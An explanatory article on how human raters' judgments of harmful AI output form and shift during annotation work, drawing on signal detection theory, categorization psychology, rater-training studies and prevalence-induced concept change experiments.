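# How human raters' concept of harm forms and drifts during annotation work

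## What do harm raters do, and what counts as drift?

Harm raters are people paid to judge whether text produced by an AI system could hurt someone. Companies and academic groups use their judgments to train language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), to train filters that block dangerous output, and to measure how safe a finished model is. People still do this work for the most advanced models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as jobs it gives to workers hired through outside platforms.

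A rater may rate hundreds of items in a row and return to the same job for months. "Harmful" has no precise boundary, so each rater has to decide what counts, and their standard can shift as they work. Psychologists have long studied such shifts in people who search X-rays and airport baggage, but there is much less direct evidence about people who rate language model output.

### The rating task

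The rater reads a prompt and one or more responses, then answers a question about them, sometimes with a plain yes or no. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 workers checked question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. About 55% of the roughly 334,000 labels were "unsafe", and raters agreed with each other on that label 82% of the time.

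In other projects, raters grade harm on a scale. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", where the top grade means severe and possibly irreversible damage. (The drift in their title is a change in the models between releases, while here the term means a change in the rater.) *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a scale that runs the other way, from 0 for completely unsafe to 5 for completely safe, and its raters score helpfulness separately.

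In the third format, raters choose between two responses. In Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at every turn. They picked the more helpful one or, in sessions meant to provoke bad behavior (red teaming), the more harmful one. Two responses to the same prompt, with a record of which the rater preferred, are called a preference pair.

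Raters get very different amounts of guidance on what counts as harmful. Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data when the team first reviewed its workforce, so a change in one person's idea of harm could affect a noticeable share of the dataset. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave their team of about 40 contractors written guidelines. For the final evaluations, these defined a harmless output as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. Harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness, except when a response was much more helpful, only slightly less harmless, and outside high-stakes fields such as medicine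 or law.

Raters have to interpret a word like "slightly" for themselves. They also have to use their own judgment when applying any definition to a borderline item, meaning one that competent raters following the same guidelines may label either way. Some teams add examples to the definition. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), raters judging online comments received a definition of harm along with samples of harmful and harmless content. Other teams set a rule for unclear cases. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the two raters agreed to label ambiguous responses non-harmful. This rule affected fewer than 1% of cases, but it was a choice about where harm begins, and the raters could have followed the opposite rule just as easily.

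### How the labels reach a model

People can't judge every sentence a language model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers adjust it on preference pairs until the response people preferred tends to get the higher number. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, trained a reward model for harm alone on pairs in which a worker had marked one response as more harmful. Their model gives harmful responses lower scores.

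Yes/no labels are used more directly, to train safety classifiers that sort text into safe and unsafe and can block the unsafe text. Ji and colleagues trained such a classifier on their labels, along with a "cost model" that scores how harmful a response is. Training pushes the cost below zero for responses labeled safe and above zero for those labeled unsafe, so zero marks the raters' boundary between the two.

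Some harm labels now come from language models instead of people. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with a language model's comparisons. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, three language models voted on whether each response was safe.

### Criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory offers a model of a rater's judgment that can help identify what has changed when their labels change. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), written at a large technology company, applies the theory to people who decide whether posts break a policy against bullying. In this model, each post leaves the rater with an impression of some strength, and the rater reports a violation if that strength exceeds a certain level, called the criterion. The theory describes behavior, so it doesn't require raters to be able to name their criterion.

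Impressions are noisy. Suppose that harmless items produce impressions averaging 0 and harmful items produce impressions averaging 2, both spread in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so any criterion puts some items on the wrong side. A rater with a criterion of 1.0 flags 84% of the harmful items and 16% of the harmless ones. If the criterion drops to 0.5, the same rater flags 93% of the harmful items and 31% of the harmless ones, even though their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed.

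That ability is called sensitivity, written *d′*. It is the distance between the two averages in units of the standard deviation, here 2. Both quantities can be worked out from a rater's record. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work for errors, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

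*H* is the share of harmful items flagged, *F* is the share of harmless items flagged, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations. The formula measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages, so the rater in the example goes from *c* = 0 to *c* = −0.5 while *d′* stays at 2.

The table also includes two more cases with the same rater. In one, the rater's impressions become twice as noisy. In the other, the rater doesn't change but harmful items become rarer.

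| Situation | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | All items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1.0, half the items harmful | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Criterion falls to 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 62% |
| Impressions twice as noisy (*d′* falls to 1) | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Only 10% of items harmful, same rater | 84% | 16% | 23% |

The last column is the easiest for a project manager to see, but it does not reliably show whether the rater has changed. It stays at 50% when the rater gets much worse, and it can drop by more than half even though the rater has not changed.

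The best position for the criterion depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Fairness On The Ground* shows how to work backwards from a rater's errors to the relative weights that would justify them. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, a criterion of 1.0 suits a rater who considers both errors equally bad. At 0.5, the rater acts as though missing a harmful item were about 2.7 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. A criterion that slides during a shift therefore changes the rating policy without anyone deciding to change it.

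The model has limits. Estimating *H* and *F* requires a correct answer for each item, which in practice is the verdict of an expert on the guidelines. Two bell curves also fit badly when items fall into three groups (plainly harmful, plainly harmless and truly ambiguous). *Fairness On The Ground* warns of wrong estimates in this case, and harm rating may well be an example of it. Most items are also easy (a birthday greeting is harmless under almost any criterion), so a rater's boundary can move some way while changing the labels of only the borderline items.

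### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a systematic change over time in how the same rater labels the same kind of item. The simplest kind is a moved criterion, which makes labels switch mostly in one direction. A rater who has become stricter about harm flags items they used to pass and seldom passes items they used to flag. The best-documented cause is a change in prevalence, the share of items in the stream that belong to the category the rater is looking for. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews visual search experiments and describes a consistent pattern in which rarer targets shift the criterion but leave sensitivity largely unchanged. The direction of the shift varies, and in some tasks people widen a category as its members become rare, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change.

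A shift in a rater's criterion for harm should affect choices between two responses less than yes/no judgments, because the rater only has to compare their impressions of the two. The problem returns when a ranking depends on yes/no judgments. Ji and colleagues required every safe response to rank above every unsafe one, so a shift in what counted as unsafe could also reorder their preference data.

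When a rater's sensitivity falls, they miss more harmful items and also flag more harmless ones, so their labels switch in both directions. In the clearest example, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labeled 200 images in sequence, and finds 18 whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. Some of them had probably stopped paying attention. But one who passed the built-in attention checks improved over the first trials, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Because these images have right answers, the result shows that a diligent person's accuracy can fall within a session, but it can't show how often this happens when people rate harm.

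The remaining kind of drift is a change in how a rater weighs the features that make something harmful. These features include how dangerous the information is, how insulting the tone is, and how vulnerable the likely reader is. Suppose a rater gradually comes to care more about tone and less about information. The rater now flags a rude but innocuous reply and passes a courteous one with hazardous instructions. Labels change in both directions, as they do when sensitivity falls, but here the changes follow the replies' tone and information. Signal detection theory has only one axis, so scoring this rater against a fixed expert standard would probably show a loss of sensitivity, although the rater may be applying the new concept with perfect consistency.

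Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed something similar in *Who Validates the Validators?*. Nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets, and five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, which gave weight to features that previously had none. Participants also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two began by failing any output that contained an entity that was not a proper noun, and later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. This change is closer to relaxing the criterion on a single feature. Evidently, the two kinds of drift can occur together in one short sitting. The task did not involve harm, but harm has at least as many features to reweigh.

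### What can pass for drift

Random error is the commonest impostor. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's true judgment, and lists inattention, fatigue and ambiguous instructions among its causes. Noise at a steady rate is not drift; noise that grows is a fall in sensitivity. (Lasting differences between raters, who may each apply a steady standard of their own, are a separate matter again.)

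Repeating items without telling the rater helps to separate noise from drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, had two raters mark passages they found annoying and included 80 unannounced repeats. One rater kept 61 of the 80 labels, with three switches into "annoying" and four out of it, which is what chance would produce. The other kept 67, with two switches in and none out, too few to show whether the rater had drifted. But that rater called 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day, and the rate was flat within each batch. The rater's criterion seems to have changed between the two days. The second batch also came after the researchers had analyzed the first, so the rater may have known what to look for.

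A change in the mix of items can also look like drift, as the last row of the table shows. In real projects the mix rarely stays the same, because developers keep replacing the model that writes the responses. Bai and colleagues updated theirs roughly weekly for about five weeks, though in that phase they collected only helpfulness comparisons. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that its participants changed their criteria in response to the particular outputs they saw. A changed mix can also cause real drift by altering prevalence, so finding one does not rule out drift.

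Finally, the people running a project may change the rules. For the comparison tests in *Constitutional AI*, researchers told workers to prefer thoughtful harmless answers to evasive ones, whereas earlier workers had picked the more harmless answer. The harmlessness gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the earlier work. The paper attributes this to the new instruction, but the tests also used a different supplier of workers, which makes the cause harder to identify. Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the question required too much speculation about how people would use it.

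Software engineers tend to use one term for all of this. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) uses "annotation drift" to cover changes in people, departures from the team and rewritten procedures. But these problems need different remedies. After a procedure is rewritten, the old labels need to be converted to the new standard, whereas a tired rater needs a break.

Drift can be an improvement. A new rater who at first flags every mention of a drug, and a week later flags only answers that would help someone misuse one, has drifted toward the guidelines. Shankar and colleagues compare their participants to teachers who revise a grading rubric as they discover the mistakes students make. Distinguishing this kind of learning from decay requires an outside standard, such as an expert's labels for the same items. Teachers can regrade early papers after revising a rubric.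 If nobody relabels the rater's first week of items, the dataset keeps labels from both standards, and a model is trained on them with no indication of which standard produced each label.

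## How does a rater come to have a concept of harm?

New raters arrive with an everyday idea of harm, and a project tries to align it with other raters' ideas through guidelines, worked examples, practice items and corrections. The concept they end up with depends on what people store when they learn a category, which psychologists have debated for half a century. People might store a rule, an average or a set of remembered cases, and each would drift in a different way. The psychologists' experiments used shapes, faces, dot patterns and household nouns, so applying the results to harm raters takes some inference.

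### Rules and typical cases

The simplest possibility is that a rater learns a rule, such as "flag any response with working instructions for a weapon." Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, call such concepts "well-defined", meaning that every member has certain features and anything with those features is a member. A rater with a well-defined concept could state its boundary, which would move only if the rater changed the rule.

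Few everyday categories seem to work like this. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things from six categories, including furniture, fruit and weapons. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even the attribute that all the fruits shared, "you eat it," applies to plenty of things that aren't fruit. Members of a category overlapped in patches, the way relatives do, and the ones that shared the most attributes with other members were the ones people considered most typical. (The weapons ran from guns, the best example, down to screwdrivers, with words in 18th place out of 20.)

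Harmful text is probably a category of this sort. A slur, a recipe for nerve gas and a stranger's home address have almost nothing in common except that they could make somebody suffer, and honest criticism could do that too.

Categories like these have unclear boundaries even for one person. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided in two separate sessions whether each of 540 things belonged to a named category. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but on intermediate cases such as bookends they disagreed with each other, and often with their own earlier answers. So when a harm rater gives a borderline item two different labels, the inconsistency may just be normal for ordinary concepts.

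If people don't learn a definition, they may learn an average of the examples they see. Medin and Schaffer trace this idea to Michael Posner and Steven Keele, who proposed in 1968 that people form an impression of a category's central tendency, called a prototype, and judge new items by how close they come to it. Two findings seemed to support this idea. People classify the average pattern, which they have never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on. Over several days, they also forget the training patterns faster than they lose the ability to classify the average.

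On a prototype account, a rater would remember a typical harmful response and a typical harmless one. Suppose responses could be scored for severity from 0 to 10, and a new rater has seen two harmless ones, at 1 and 3, and two harmful ones, at 7 and 9. The typical cases are the averages, 2 and 8, and the boundary is halfway between them, at 5. If the rater then labels a response at 6 harmful and includes it in the average, the typical harmful case moves to 7.3 and the boundary to 4.7. The prototype therefore moves with the responses a rater has seen, but each new one moves it less as the total grows.

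### Remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer argued that people can do all this without an average. In their theory, a new item reminds a person of similar items they have met before, called exemplars, and the person judges it by the categories those items belonged to. The probability of choosing a category is the new item's total similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its total similarity to everything remembered. Robert Nosofsky later generalized the model to features that vary continuously, and *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* applies that version to recognition memory as well. Similarity there falls off exponentially with distance. For a single severity scale, this gives

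$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{h \in H} e^{-|x-h|}}{\sum_{h \in H} e^{-|x-h|} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{-|x-n|}}$$

where *x* is the new item's severity and *H* and *N* are the remembered harmful and harmless cases.

Suppose the same rater, who remembers harmless cases at 1 and 3 and harmful ones at 7 and 9, sees an item at 5. The harmful cases are 2 and 4 steps away, so their similarities to the item are e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, which add up to about 0.154. The harmless cases are equally far away, so their similarities have the same total, and the rater calls the item harmful with probability 0.50.

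Now suppose that before seeing the item at 5, the rater had labeled one at 6 harmful and remembered it that way. It is only one step from 5, so it adds e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 to the harmful side, more than twice what the other two harmful cases contribute together. The probability becomes

$$\frac{0.154 + 0.368}{0.154 + 0.368 + 0.154} \approx 0.77$$

One decision has made the rater fairly confident that the item at 5 is harmful, when both labels were equally likely before. It has moved the point of indifference from 5.0 to 4.4, about twice as far as under the prototype account. If the rater then labels the item at 5 harmful, as is now likely, the point of indifference drops again, to 3.9, because each decision makes another in the same direction easier.

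By the same formula, the rater had an 88% chance of calling the item at 6 harmful and a 12% chance of calling it harmless. If the rater had called it harmless, the probability of calling the item at 5 harmful would have fallen to 0.23. One noisy judgment could therefore lead two raters with identical training to opposite views of the same borderline item.

The effect is largest at the start, when the rater remembers few cases. If the rater remembered ten cases at each of the four original positions, the same decision about the item at 6 would raise the probability at 5 only to 0.55. Practicing on many items with known answers should therefore make a rater's judgments shift less with each new decision, though the formula weights every memory equally and people presumably don't.

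Across four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer's model consistently fit people's choices better than prototype models. The experiments relied on the theories treating close resemblance differently. Medin and Schaffer's model multiplies similarities across features, so an item that closely resembles one remembered case can have a higher total similarity than an item that moderately resembles two. Suppose that each mismatch on one of four features halves similarity. A new item that differs from one remembered case in one feature and from another in three has a total similarity of 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. An item that differs from both cases in two features has the same number of mismatches, but its total similarity is only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

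If raters judge new content by its similarity to remembered examples, the worked examples in a set of guidelines would have a lot of influence. If the only example of self-harm content is a poem, raters may become quick to flag poems about despair and slower to flag a matter-of-fact question about the same thing. Medin and Schaffer's model also multiplies similarities across features, so one difference can outweigh many similarities. Their example is a mannequin, which resembles a human being in most respects but which nobody mistakes for one.

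Memory is also selective. Someone who suspects that color decides the category may store very little about shape, so later comparisons cannot use it. Similarly, a rater who spends the first week looking for dangerous information may have no useful memory of how polite the responses were. If the project then adds questions about tone, the rater has to build that part of the concept from new items.

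### Boundaries and habits

In a fourth account, that of decision-bound models, people learn which response goes with each region of the space of possible items. *Toward a dual-learning systems model of speech category learning* describes these models alongside prototype and exemplar models. The simplest example is the criterion in signal detection theory, which is a boundary on one dimension. With two dimensions, the boundary becomes a line, and its angle can show how a person uses the two dimensions to decide.

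Responses can be plotted on a chart with the danger of the information on the horizontal axis and the hostility of the tone on the vertical axis. A rater who flags everything above a certain level of danger divides the chart with a vertical line. A rater who weighs the two together, so that moderately dangerous information becomes unacceptable when it comes with encouragement to use it, divides the chart diagonally. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* relies on this contrast, which decades of work by F. Gregory Ashby and others have established for simple visual categories. People who follow a one-dimensional rule produce vertical or horizontal boundaries, while people who have learned by habit produce boundaries close to the best available one, whatever its angle.

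Ashby and colleagues attribute the contrast to two learning systems. As *Category learning difficulties in ADHD across modalities and multiple learning systems* summarizes the theory, the first system tests hypotheses that people can put into words, and depends on working memory and attention. The second gradually links items to responses through reinforcement, and suits categories whose boundary is hard to describe. Raters use the first system to learn from guidelines. Much of what separates harmful from harmless text is hard to put into words, so the second system is better suited to learning it, but that system needs feedback, and raters often get little once training ends.

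No single account clearly explains raters' concept of harm best. A plausible guess is that raters apply rules to the cases the guidelines describe and judge the rest by their resemblance to remembered cases. If so, the labels for borderline items depend most on what the rater happens to remember.

### When raters learn from their own answers

The step from 0.50 to 0.77 depends on the assumption that the rater treats their own label as though it were a correct answer. Otherwise, the label couldn't change later judgments. The standard theories don't make this assumption. In them, people learn while someone is telling them the right answers, and the concept is fixed after that.

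Zhu, Gibson and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive Models of Test-Item Effects in Human Category Learning*, found evidence that people do something like this. They taught 40 students to sort unfamiliar shapes that varied along a single scale from −2 to 2. In ten training trials, the students saw only the two extremes and received feedback. They then all classified the same 81 shapes, spaced evenly along the scale, without feedback. Half of the students started at the left end and half at the right.

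The order made a large difference. For a shape at −0.5, only 4 of the 20 students who had started on the left chose the right-hand category, compared with 15 of the 20 who had started on the right. Over about a third of the scale, the majorities in the two groups chose opposite labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that because the early shapes were easy, the students labeled them with confidence, and those labels then served as extra training for one category.

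Since neighboring shapes were almost identical, some students may have just kept pressing the same key. An earlier experiment that Zhu and colleagues review is less open to this objection, because it drew most of the test shapes at random. One group's test shapes clustered further to the left than the training examples, and the other group's clustered further to the right. The groups' boundaries coincided over the first 50 test shapes but had clearly separated by the last 50 of 795, although nobody had told the students anything about the categories in the meantime.

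Zhu and colleagues then modified exemplar and prototype models to keep learning from unlabeled items. Their exemplar version stores each item with the person's degree of belief rather than an all-or-nothing answer. In the example above, the rater would remember the item at 6 as 88% harmful, and the probability at 5 would still rise, but only to 0.71 instead of 0.77.

People can even learn a category without training. Zhu and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery in which untrained people picked out the members of a category because the test items contained a cluster. Zaki and Nosofsky, in *A high-distortion enhancement effect in the prototype-learning paradigm*, showed that learning during a test can be strong enough to confuse researchers about what people learned before it. If a project gives new raters a sparse definition of harm and many items to rate,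 the raters may therefore learn much of the concept from the items.

Whether practice without feedback is a problem depends on where the rater starts. Bröker, Holt and colleagues, in *Demystifying unsupervised learning* (2024), reviewed studies in which such practice sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. They argue that people strengthen whatever they already predict, so those who are mostly right improve and those who are mostly wrong get worse or stay the same. Their example is a person who tells sheep from goats by the wool. Each time this person calls a woolly goat a sheep, the mistake becomes more ingrained, and they never learn to look at the tail, which goats hold up and sheep can't. A rater who uses rudeness as a guide to harm likewise becomes more set in that habit and doesn't learn a better one.

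Experience alone doesn't fix this. The Max Planck Society's *Learning without feedback* gives the example of radiologists, who get structured feedback early in their careers and gradually lose it. The evidence suggests that they often stop improving, even though they keep practicing.

### Training raters to agree

Teams that label harmful text try to prevent such private concepts from forming. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes one such effort in unusual detail. Before Myanmar's 2020 election, the researchers recruited eight native Burmese speakers to label Facebook posts as hate speech or not.

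The team started with a definition adapted from the United Nations' and added a list of protected characteristics from Facebook's. Their guidelines included examples of posts that were hate speech and posts that were not. For instance, a post calling the Burmese military corrupt is not hate speech, because the military is not a protected group. Legal experts in Yangon reviewed a draft and asked for an exhaustive list of protected characteristics, because a few examples would leave too much to each rater's judgment. They also warned that no wording would fully settle what counts as an "attack."

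The raters attended a 90-minute training session by video and then worked in pairs. For four days, both members of a pair labeled the same 100 posts separately, then discussed their disagreements with each other and with the trainer. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the fourth.

Judging by the published label counts, this gain is smaller than it looks. The eight raters applied the label "hate speech" 286 times out of 800 on the first day, 48 times on the second, 19 on the third and 43 on the fourth. When almost every label is "no," two raters will agree most of the time by chance. Given how often each rater said "yes," chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement on the first day and 90% on the fourth. By a rough calculation, the pairs achieved a quarter of the possible agreement above chance on the first day and three-tenths on the fourth,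 which is a small improvement.

Nkemelu and colleagues chose percentage agreement, knowing that it ignores chance, because the usual corrections for chance are unreliable when a category is rare. If one rater finds the only hateful post in a batch of 100 and the other finds none, they agree on 99% of the posts, but their Cohen's kappa (a score for agreement beyond chance) is zero, and neither number describes their agreement well.

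The researchers had shuffled the posts, so the second day's batch should have contained about as much hate speech as the first. The fall from 286 labels to 48 must therefore come mostly from the raters, whose criterion for labeling a post as hate speech rose steeply overnight. This is one of the clearest measured changes of criterion in people rating harmful text, and the project caused it deliberately. The study had no comparison group that practiced without discussion, so it can't show how much of the change came from talking to a partner.

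Individual raters also disagreed widely at first. On the first day, two partners read the same 100 posts, and one flagged 59 while the other flagged 13. After one discussion, they flagged 3 and 2.

Refining the guidelines can also raise agreement. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) worked with enthymemes, arguments with an unstated part, which are at least as hard to pin down as harm. For example, someone who refuses a COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies" is relying on the unstated premise that vaccines cause infertility. Three graduate students labeled 156 tweets in four sets and met after each set to compare their decisions.

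The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. When the students judged whether a tweet contained an enthymeme at all, alpha was 0.018 in the first set, close to chance, even though they had been told what to look for. From the second set on, they had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, and agreement improved. Before the third set, the team specified which political topics counted, with examples for each, and alpha reached 0.454.

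In the fourth set, agreement fell back to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the fall to one student whose work deteriorated in streaks, particularly toward the end of each set, and they excluded this student from the final project. But the student agreed well with one of the others in that same set (a kappa of 0.746), which doesn't entirely fit this explanation. Some of the rise and fall may also be chance, since each set had only 40 tweets and the tweets were different each time. In the main project, newly selected raters who had gone through training and feedback reached an alpha of 0.516.

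### A better concept or a shared one?

Agreement measures compare raters only with each other, so they don't detect errors that raters share. If a pair decides to flag only posts that contain a slur, their labels will match almost perfectly, but they will miss most other harmful posts. Discussion can lead to shared errors without anyone noticing, for instance when a less confident rater adopts a partner's view. Nkemelu and colleagues recognized this risk and asked each pair to confirm its results with the trainer. This ties the pairs to one expert's concept of harm, so it helps only if that concept is right.

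Raters can also choose the same label while holding different concepts. Pastor and Oostdijk's raters wrote out their reasoning, which showed that people sometimes gave a tweet the same label for different reasons. The student with the unreliable streaks may be an extreme example, since off-topic reasoning can still lead to the popular answer. Two harm raters might both flag a rude reply containing dangerous instructions, one for the rudeness and the other for the instructions, and then disagree about a polite reply containing the same instructions.

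Pastor and Oostdijk had two further people review every tweet in their data with the original raters' answers in view. These reviewers agreed with the raters more than the raters agreed among themselves. The researchers don't take this as evidence that the majority was right, because choosing among existing answers pulls people toward the most common one.

A fairer test would give trained raters new items that experts on the guidelines had already labeled in private. Raters whose concept had improved should agree more with the experts than they did before training. Raters who had merely converged would agree with their training partners, but no more than before with the experts or with people trained in another group. Both projects show that raters can converge within days, but neither gives much reason to think that they converged on the best available concept.

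There may not always be a better concept of harm for raters to learn. Guidelines can specify whether insults to politicians count as harm, and a rater who learns the answer has improved. But when the people who wrote the guidelines never considered a case, the raters set the policy themselves by discussing it, and agreement among them is about the most anyone can expect.

### Finding out what harm means by labeling it

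Todd Kulesza and colleagues named this process "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). They used the term for a change in a person's idea of a category while they are labeling examples of it. Even with innocuous categories, such as web pages about travel, people had to work out what the categories meant as they labeled. The researchers built an interface that let people sort similar items into groups within each label. In a controlled laboratory study, people labeled more consistently with it than with ordinary labeling.

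Shankar and colleagues saw the same problem in the developers who revised their grading criteria partway through, and called it criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they discover their criteria partly by grading. If that is right, guidelines written beforehand will never be enough, however careful they are, because some of the hard questions appear only in the data.

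Pastor and Oostdijk's project supports this and shows how a team can plan for it. They told the students to invent their own subcategories, sort cases from easy to hard, and refine the subcategories before the next set. The biggest recurring dispute was over what counted as controversial content, since some tweets made sweeping political claims without clearly being about COVID or immigration. The team settled on content that could influence opinion, perception or behavior on those two subjects. For the final project, five raters labeled the same 186 tweets and discussed the results. The team then made its last additions to the guidelines and kept them fixed after that.

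Concept evolution differs from the self-reinforcement that Zhu and colleagues describe, although both can change a rater's labels within an afternoon. A rater whose concept evolves notices a new kind of case and decides how to label it, so they can usually explain the change and go back to fix earlier labels. In self-reinforcement, the rater's boundary shifts gradually toward the labels they have been giving, without their having to notice or decide anything, and they may feel increasingly sure of it. Asking raters to record new rules as they adopt them would catch much of the deliberate change but very little of the gradual shift.

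A rater's concept of harm can change even when the guidelines stay the same, and sometimes it should. Nkemelu and colleagues report that new hate terms appeared quickly as political and social concerns changed, and that people found creative ways to disguise hateful posts. A rater who kept the concept they had at the end of training would have missed more hateful posts every month.

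## Does the boundary of "harmful" move when harmful items become rare?

A rater's idea of harm can also change because the mix of items changes. If a developer replaces an unsafe model with a safer one, clearly harmful responses become rare, and raters see mostly harmless and borderline ones. Experiments on other judgments suggest that raters would then start to flag borderline items they used to pass, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. No published experiment appears to have varied how common harmful items are for people rating toxic comments or language model responses, so applying the effect to these raters is an inference from those other judgments.

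### Blue dots

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with a total of 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and decided whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. The other group started with the same mix, but after 200 dots the blue share fell in steps, to 6% from dot 351 onward.

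The researchers then compared the first 200 answers with the last 200. In the stable group, students called each color blue about as often at the end as at the beginning. In the other group, they called more of the intermediate dots blue at the end, including purple dots they had earlier called "not blue."

This looks like a lower criterion, but Levari and colleagues did not calculate *c* or *d′*, because the question of whether a purplish dot is blue has no correct answer. Instead, they used a logistic regression to test whether the relation between a dot's color and the students' answers changed differently over time in the two groups.

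The first study had only 10 or 11 students per group and needed repeating. The next four studies repeated it under varied conditions. The table gives the regression coefficient for each group's difference from a stable group. Positive coefficients indicate a wider concept of blue, and negative ones a narrower concept. The coefficients do not directly measure how far the boundary moved, so they are most useful for comparing groups within a study.

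| Study | Students | Condition | Blue dots | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | Told that blue dots would become rarer | 50% to 6% | 21.7 |
| 3 | 91 | No special instruction | 50% to 6% | 22.0 |
| 3 | | Told to answer consistently | 50% to 6% | 27.8 |
| 3 | | Told to answer consistently and offered a bonus | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
| 4 | 37 | Gradual fall | 50% to 6% | 15.9 |
| 4 | | Sudden fall | 50% to 6% | 15.3 |
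| 5 | 22 | Rise instead of fall | 6% to 50% | −8.1 |

Forewarning did not prevent the shift. Asking students to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again did not prevent it either, and the coefficient was higher for the students who received only this instruction. The bonus, $10 for each of the five most consistent participants, lowered the coefficient by about 30% compared with no special instruction, but a clear shift remained. A sudden fall had about the same effect as a gradual one, so the shift does not depend on people failing to notice a slow change.

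In Study 5, when blue dots became more common, students called fewer intermediate dots blue. This rules out some simple alternative explanations, such as students becoming more willing to press "blue" as they got tired or bored, which should have happened whichever way the mix changed. Similarly, harm raters who move from ordinary conversations to a set of deliberate attacks on a model might become more lenient about borderline responses.

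### Threatening faces and unethical research

The last two studies used social and moral judgments, which are closer to judgments of harm than color judgments are, and had the same basic result. In Study 6, 48 students decided whether each of 800 computer-generated faces belonged to someone who was a threat. The faces came from a 60-step sequence that blended the least threatening faces in an existing set into the most threatening. When the share of faces from the threatening half of the sequence fell from 50% to 6%, students began to see more of the intermediate faces as threats.

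Study 7 is the closest to harm rating. The researchers asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Many of the decisions depended on what could acceptably be done to people. One clearly unethical proposal had participants lick frozen human feces, while an ethical one had them list cities they wanted to visit. The researchers considered another proposal ambiguous, in which participants would receive a plant as a natural remedy for itching when it would really cause itching.

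For the stable group, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other group, the share stayed at a third for 96 proposals and then fell in steps to about 4%, so only about three of the last 72 were unethical. Students in this second group rejected more of the ambiguous proposals in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, while the stable group's rejection rate for ambiguous proposals did not change.

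The study used 80 unethical, 80 ambiguous and 113 ethical proposals. These are exactly the totals it would need if no proposal appeared twice and a third of the sequence was always ambiguous, with ethical proposals replacing the missing unethical ones. In that case, the students kept seeing plenty of ambiguous proposals and didn't reverse their decisions on any particular one. They treated later ambiguous proposals more harshly than earlier ones with similar ratings.

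The paper's "objective ethicality" score for each proposal is the average answer of other people, online raters who judged on a seven-point scale whether the experiment should be allowed. Proposals with averages above 4 and up to 6 counted as ambiguous, so raters on average leaned toward approving the ambiguous proposals. The ratings had high reliability (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85), but alpha rises with the number of ratings it combines, so it does not show that any two raters would usually agree.

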